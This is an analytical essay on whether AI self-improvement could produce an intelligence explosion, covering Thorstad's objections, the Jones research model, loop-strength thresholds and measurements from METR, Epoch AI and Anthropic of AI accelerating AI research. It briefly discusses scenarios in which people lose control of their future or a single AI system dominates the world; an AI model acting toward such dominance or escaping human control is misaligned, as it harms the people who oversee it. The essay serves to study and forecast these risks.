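Thorstad also says at one point that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his example shows only that it would limit the speed. Research that ran ten times faster would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if every generation of AI takes the same minimum time to produce, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be very fast under that constraint.

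Even so, this is the hardest of Thorstad's objections to answer, because a bottleneck can limit progress from the start. A three-month training run delays the first round of improvement as much as the tenth, whereas rising difficulty becomes severe only after many rounds. Supporters have to show, task by task, that AI can speed up or work around the slowest parts of AI research, and they have little evidence of this so far.

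### Physical limits

Thorstad also takes his examples of physical limits from Moore's law. As engineers pack more transistors into the same area, they have to feed more energy through it, and the chip can overheat. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects begin to interfere with them. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has.

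A commenter on *Summary* questioned the point about energy, saying that energy costs have not grown faster than computation. Thorstad replied that engineers have written extensively about how hard it is to remove heat from chips, and that Sam Altman had said even human-level AI would need a revolution in energy.

Each calculation can use less energy while total demand for electricity keeps rising, because companies run many more calculations. Physical limits mean that growth must level off eventually, but they don't show that it will do so near the human level. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chips could improve a millionfold. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, chips could still become a thousand times better.

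### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence does not seem to grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would claim.

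He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose by roughly the same amount in each period. If intelligence behaves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

But some of this evidence depends on the scale used. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade, which is exponential growth. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raised this problem against supporters of the singularity, noting that exponential growth becomes linear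 if people measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The problem applies equally to Thorstad's use of chess ratings.

Thorstad invites critics of these measures to propose others that show consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete without help, measured by the time they take a human. An hour is a fixed unit, so this measure avoids the difficulty with Elo, but a system that can do a 40-hour programming task is not necessarily forty times as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task.

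The older and more basic doubt is whether general intelligence is a single quantity at all. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and poor at running a shop, and there is no rule for combining the two abilities into one score. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and treats as separate questions what intelligence is and whether it has an upper bound. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the problem of measurement among Walsh's objections, along with the complaint that supporters treat the human level as a special threshold.

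These doubts damage any claim that AI will become "a thousand times as intelligent" as people, but they do less harm to a forecast of how much research AI could do. The human level matters to that forecast because it is roughly the point at which AI could replace the people who now improve it. A company can count how many researchers' work its AI systems do, and what that work costs, without measuring their intelligence. If the cost fell quickly enough, machines could do vastly more research than people, even if no single machine were much cleverer than a good scientist. Thorstad's point about hardware therefore counts against forecasts that infer superintelligence from faster chips, but not against this one.

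### Objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis, which ties gains in design ability to gains in intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

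Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the relationship will hold after many rounds of improvement. Using the example this way also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These objections succeed in leaving the proportionality thesis without support, although they don't show that it is false.

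Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve near the human level. Thorstad objects that some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but show only that AI would improve, not that there would be an intelligence explosion. For example, a machine might learn a lot from reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". Other scenarios, such as a single software insight that produces superintelligence, seem to Thorstad merely to restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

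The third complaint is about Bostrom's assumption that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. If so, each unit of improvement would have become easier as capacity rose, which is what produces hyperbolic growth in his model. Thorstad answers that research effort rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence improved far more slowly than hardware. He concludes that improvement has been getting harder.

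The eighteen-fold figure isn't enough on its own to support that conclusion. It refers to the effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom's model uses the effort needed for each additional unit, and later doublings add far more units than early ones. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would have multiplied chip capacity about three-million-fold, so the effort per added unit fell more than a hundred-thousandfold, though less steeply than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad is right that Bostrom misread the history, but Thorstad's own conclusion depends on the gap between hardware and intelligence, and therefore on how to measure intelligence, which remains unsettled.

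### A shorter burst of growth

Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue across many orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the singularity* separates this strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly says that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

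A commenter on *Summary* asked why growth would have to last, when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter thought the break would come as soon as people stopped being the most intelligent agents and lost control of their future.

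Thorstad's comparison leaves out speed. The world of 2000 was very different from the world of 1800, but people had two centuries to adjust. A change of the same size within two years would be sudden, even if growth then stopped. It might not be a singularity as Thorstad defines it, but governments and citizens would face many of the same problems.

His objections are also weaker against a short burst of growth. He concedes that rising difficulty may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and physical limits are probably further away than that. A forecast of a shorter burst needs less evidence. But bottlenecks remain a serious obstacle because they could prevent the burst from starting.

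Thorstad points out that if AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. People would also have longer to study the dangers, and later generations might be better informed and better able to pay for protection. These advantages depend on slow progress, so a burst of growth that lasted a year and then levelled off would provide very few of them.

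## Under what conditions self-improvement keeps accelerating

As Thorstad argues, each advance tends to need more research effort than the last, but AI could also supply more of that effort. In a standard economic model of research, whether the supply grows faster than the need depends on how two numbers compare.

### The Jones model with AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Toby Ord of Oxford University applies it to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The rate of progress depends on the number of researchers and on the ideas they have already found:

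dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of AI capability. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

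Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. People can keep it steady only by continually adding researchers, as the chip industry did.

If AI systems do all the research, the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently they run. A company with computing power H can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles, so L = H × A. Putting this into the first equation gives:

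dA/dt = δH^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δH^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, δH^λ is a fixed number, which we can call k. Writing r for the exponent 1+λ−β leaves:

dA/dt = kA^r

The percentage growth rate is now kA^(r−1). It rises with A if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is 1. Since r = 1+λ−β, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency enlarges the AI workforce, which alone would raise the growth rate by 62 per cent, but it also leaves harder problems, which alone would cut the rate by 29 per cent. Together, the two effects raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.7, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13 per cent.

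In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound because a company could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent.

### A small change in the exponent

The table follows three values of r, with A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
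|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

At r = 0.8, the growth rate halves over the five years, but efficiency rises 32-fold. At r = 1.2, the growth rate is five times its starting value by the end of the fourth year, and the curve reaches infinity a year later. The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the highest is only about a fifth above the average of the other two, and rough measurements of AI progress could easily miss that gap.

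Steady exponential growth would require r to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought suggest that people might hold it there. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus close to its own tipping point for long periods. Governments might likewise slow AI research when progress seemed too fast and remove barriers when it seemed too slow.

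### The return to research

Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for a different ratio, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the Jones model with steady growth, this ratio is λ/β. When λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, their r is 1.4, while the exponent in the worked example is 1.2. Both have their threshold at 1 because both equal 1 when λ equals β. From here on, "return to research" means λ/β.

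They explain the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, later doublings come faster still. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

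Researchers estimate the return from past data by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on an analysis of image-recognition programs by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training these programs doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its median estimate of the return was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

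Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. These fields are less relevant because several of the programs don't use deep learning. The image-recognition figure also has weaknesses. It relies on a count of authors, which doesn't show how good they were or how much computing power they had. It also concerns the cost of training a program, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running programs. Eth and Davidson answer this last objection by citing OpenAI's finding that the two costs fell at nearly the same pace in image recognition.

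They then adjust the estimate upwards. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways of prompting a model, might double the return. New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might plausibly double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

Researchers were also getting more and faster computers during this time, which may explain part of this progress. Eth and Davidson therefore cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a constant amount of hardware. That range includes the threshold, so the historical record can't establish whether software progress would accelerate by itself. It does show that acceleration is a serious possibility, and that doublings of research effort have often produced roughly as many doublings of efficiency.

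How far the return is from 1 also matters. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even the slower path would be fast at first, perhaps comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

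### The strength of the whole loop

The calculation so far applies when AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that also covers the present, when people still do much of the work. If the condition holds, AI progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if human labour and training compute stopped growing.

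Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs changes by 1 per cent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities of these steps gives the strength of the loop:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

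If the three numbers were 1, 0.4 and 2, their product would be 0.8. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency would then raise research effort by only 0.8 per cent, too little to keep up the pace. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, the last two numbers multiply to 1. The product then equals the return to research, so the condition is the same as before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the values using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year while research staff and computing power for experiments have grown at about the same rate. They base the response of AI capability on the observed link between training compute and the index. A tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points, so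 each point takes roughly 15 per cent more compute.

If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each point on the index also takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, so progress accelerates only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than 15 per cent more productive.

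Nobody has measured this gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and had made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

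They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. Engineering is also only one part of research, so a large gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less. The survey appeared in Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points describe slightly different changes. These problems suggest that the average over the period was below 9 per cent.

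But the average could hide a rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points had made engineers only 25 per cent more productive, the last eight would have to account for a further 3.2-fold gain, or about 15 per cent per point, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

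The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold under each estimate, assuming research effort tripled every year and everything else stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
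|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute that runs coding AI rose a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The evidence slightly favours the view that the software loop is still too weak to accelerate by itself.

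Revenue could make up the shortfall. More capable AI earns developers more money, which buys more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up, so progress can accelerate even when software alone falls short. A gain of 9 per cent per point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the others to supply. By the same formula, if each extra index point led to about 6 per cent more spending on training compute, that would be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much spending rises per point, partly because AI companies spend investors' money as well as their own revenue. These loops are also slower because chips take time to make.

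### Narrow skills and temporary spurts

A score such as the Epoch index measures capability as one quantity, but the software loop depends only on the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow skills from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient while improving slowly at work in which success is hard to check. Their formula for acceleration in algorithmic progress leaves out the broad skills.

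They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to other subjects where a computer can check the answers, including much of mathematics and programming. Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. For example, an AI system built to improve test scores might discover a way for models to learn from very little data while in use, which would help with almost any kind of work. Without such a discovery, the loop could run very fast and still not cause a break in human history.

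Acceleration could also be temporary if AI helps with only some parts of AI research, because the other parts would become a bottleneck. For example, if AI could improve only one of two training stages that use equal amounts of computing power, total efficiency could at most double.

Some parts also have little room to improve. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. A developer that measured progress during a spurt of such gains might find a loop strength above 1 and wrongly conclude that the acceleration would last.

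METR found some evidence of this pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, compare this to picking the lowest-hanging apples on a tree. The results show that an agent's success with the first few improvements is poor evidence that it will find many more. But they come from one run on one task, so they can't show how well newer agents would do in a large research programme.

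### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the rate of progress is proportional to A × log A, for example, the percentage growth rate keeps rising but A remains finite at every date. This can happen if each researcher becomes only slightly more productive as the research community grows.

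A more important reason comes from treating AI progress as a series of steps. In the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but a real AI system can help build its successor only after its developers have finished it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

The next table compares two invented series of AI systems. In the first, generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, but each adds only 1 to efficiency. In the second, generations always take 6 months, but they multiply efficiency by 2, then by 4, then by 8.

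| Generation | Shrinking time: month completed | Efficiency | Fixed time: month completed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 4 | 18 | 64 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 5 | 24 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 6 | 30 | 32,768 |

In the first series, the generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. Each generation adds 1 to efficiency, so efficiency passes every finite level before month 24. In the second series, only four generations are completed in that time. Efficiency still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date.

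Ord proves that a series of self-improving generations can reach a singularity in finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the times (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on) shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no finite-time singularity. The improvements can be small as long as they add up to more than any finite amount.

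The generation time cannot fall to zero, because training a model or making a chip takes time. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Growth would speed up while AI systems took over from people and shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, growth might settle into a very fast exponential. It would then slow as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

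This weakens forecasts of a literal singularity more than forecasts of sudden change. By month 23 in the table, the series that eventually reaches infinity is only at 5, while the series that never reaches it is at 64. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, but an explosion in the sense used here does not require this.

### Research that needs chips as well as labour

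Experiments also need chips, and a company whose AI workforce grew a hundredfold might still have the same number of computers for running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and similar work, and 10 per cent to the final training of the models it released.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. If research needs a fixed amount of compute for each researcher, a hundred times as many AI researchers with the same chips would achieve nothing extra. A less severe possibility is that research effort depends equally on both:

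research effort = √(labour × experiments)

A hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort tenfold. In the Jones model, the exponent on AI labour would fall from λ to λ/2. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, self-improvement would no longer accelerate, because 0.35 is less than 0.5.

But better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles and every experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then grow together, research effort doubles, and progress in the example accelerates again. If useful experiments have to get bigger as AI models do, this gain disappears and the number of experiments stays roughly constant. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

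Eth and Davidson are optimistic that AI researchers can often make progress with limited computing power. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power that the model itself required. Researchers might also waste fewer experiments by finding errors beforehand and stopping each run once the result was clear. They could concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving the software tools around a finished model.

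Hans Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that recent algorithms bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If that is a general feature of AI, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a company that couldn't increase its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that make good use of more compute because they expected to have more every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout the period.

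Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how far labour can replace experimental compute in AI research, using changes in the relative prices of the two. If companies use much more compute when it becomes cheaper compared with staff, they can probably replace one with the other fairly easily. If they keep the proportions about the same, they probably need both. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

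### Measurements that would settle the question

AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how companies divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders have no figures for how much goes to running AI systems. With several years of such data, outsiders could calculate the return to research instead of assuming that it is 1.

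The gain in research productivity from each new model is harder to measure. Surveys of engineers aren't enough, because people may misjudge how much AI helps them and because research includes more than engineering. A company could randomly assign some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Dividing the gain by the difference between the two models on the Epoch index would give a figure that could be measured against the 15 per cent threshold. It would also help to know what share of technical advances came from AI and which kinds of algorithm it improved, since gains confined to a few kinds could indicate a temporary spurt.

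A company could measure the compute bottleneck by randomly varying how much labour and computing power its teams receive. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human researchers. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that extra researchers alone would hardly help, a growing AI workforce would probably speed up research very little without more chips.

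These measurements could show whether a company had crossed the threshold, but not how long the company would stay above it. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards a singularity, because such growth depends on returns at levels of AI nobody has reached yet. He also suggests tracking how the elasticities change from one model to the next and how far generation times can fall. Governments could require frontier developers to report how long each stage of training takes. A loop strength above 1 across several successive models, while training times were still falling, would be much better evidence of a lasting acceleration than a single high reading.

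## What measured AI progress shows so far

For now, outsiders have to infer how strong the self-improvement loop is from test scores, developers' reports on their own work, and one outside inspection of a developer's records.

The singularity hypothesis requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and AI's own work must be the cause, because developers can also speed up progress for a while by spending more. A high level of capability or steady doubling is not evidence of a sudden change. A single rise in the growth rate, followed by steady growth, would show only that progress had sped up once.

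### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long people took, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

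The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage by how long they take people. Agents usually finish much faster. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

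The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR repeated the analysis in January 2026 with more tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the older trend. The figure depends on the starting date and later corrections. Poleg, using METR's results file, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

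The series can't show whether growth in the horizon has sped up again since then. METR added a warning in May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR would struggle to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. The measure became unreliable just as AI was taking over a noticeable share of research at Anthropic.

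METR also tested whether a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted its data better than an exponential one. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential curve fitted much better. This counts against a finite-time singularity in that period, but most of the automation that might cause one came later.

The tasks are tidier than most real work because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic scoring.

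### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, it later put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Progress on this index therefore sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since.

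A chart of time horizons in hours curves steeply upwards, while the Epoch index looks like a straight line with one bend. Much of the difference comes from the scales. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, so a steady gain in points reflects exponential growth in compute or its equivalent in better algorithms.

Before the change in 2024, the index rose by about 8 points a year, while the older METR trend has the horizon growing 3.3-fold a year. Afterwards, the index rose by about 15 points a year and the horizon grew tenfold. In both cases, each extra point corresponds roughly to a horizon 16 or 17 per cent longer. The periods covered by the two series don't match exactly, but both are consistent with a single step up in speed around 2024.

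The use of AI in AI research is an unlikely cause of that step, because Anthropic didn't release its coding agent until February 2025. The steady growth since then is weak evidence against a strong feedback loop. But the public index mostly covers released models, and a company can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside can test it.

### What developers report about their own research

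Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale devised by Epoch, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude either led or, under close direction, did large parts of over 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

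Anthropic reported all these figures itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its main measurements.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have put it in the lead on all of them at once.

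The share of the work Claude does also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which would raise that figure, but people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that writing eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast. A team might test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

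OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026. The term refers to a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, has a target date of March 2028.

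An independent test had a less favourable result. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and people who have worked on a question may be strict judges of other answers to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

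The result fits a common view of which research skills AI will acquire last. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. Existing tests therefore mostly measure the parts of research that AI already does best, and an AI system could score very well on them while people still chose every important research direction.

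### METR's inspection of Anthropic

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to finding one. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees.

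METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The table compares this rate with other estimates, including those in the system cards, the technical reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

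| Estimate | Pace, with the earlier rate as 1 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's released and unreleased models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, adding models from other developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

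METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. To raise the average, those models must lie above the earlier trend, as they would if the growth rate kept rising. But only a few models are involved, and the interval around METR's estimate contains both 1.7 and 1.9.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

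METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On that guess, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

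Employees reported a far larger effect in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's output can rise without the company moving faster. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

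METR's own estimate has serious limits too. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

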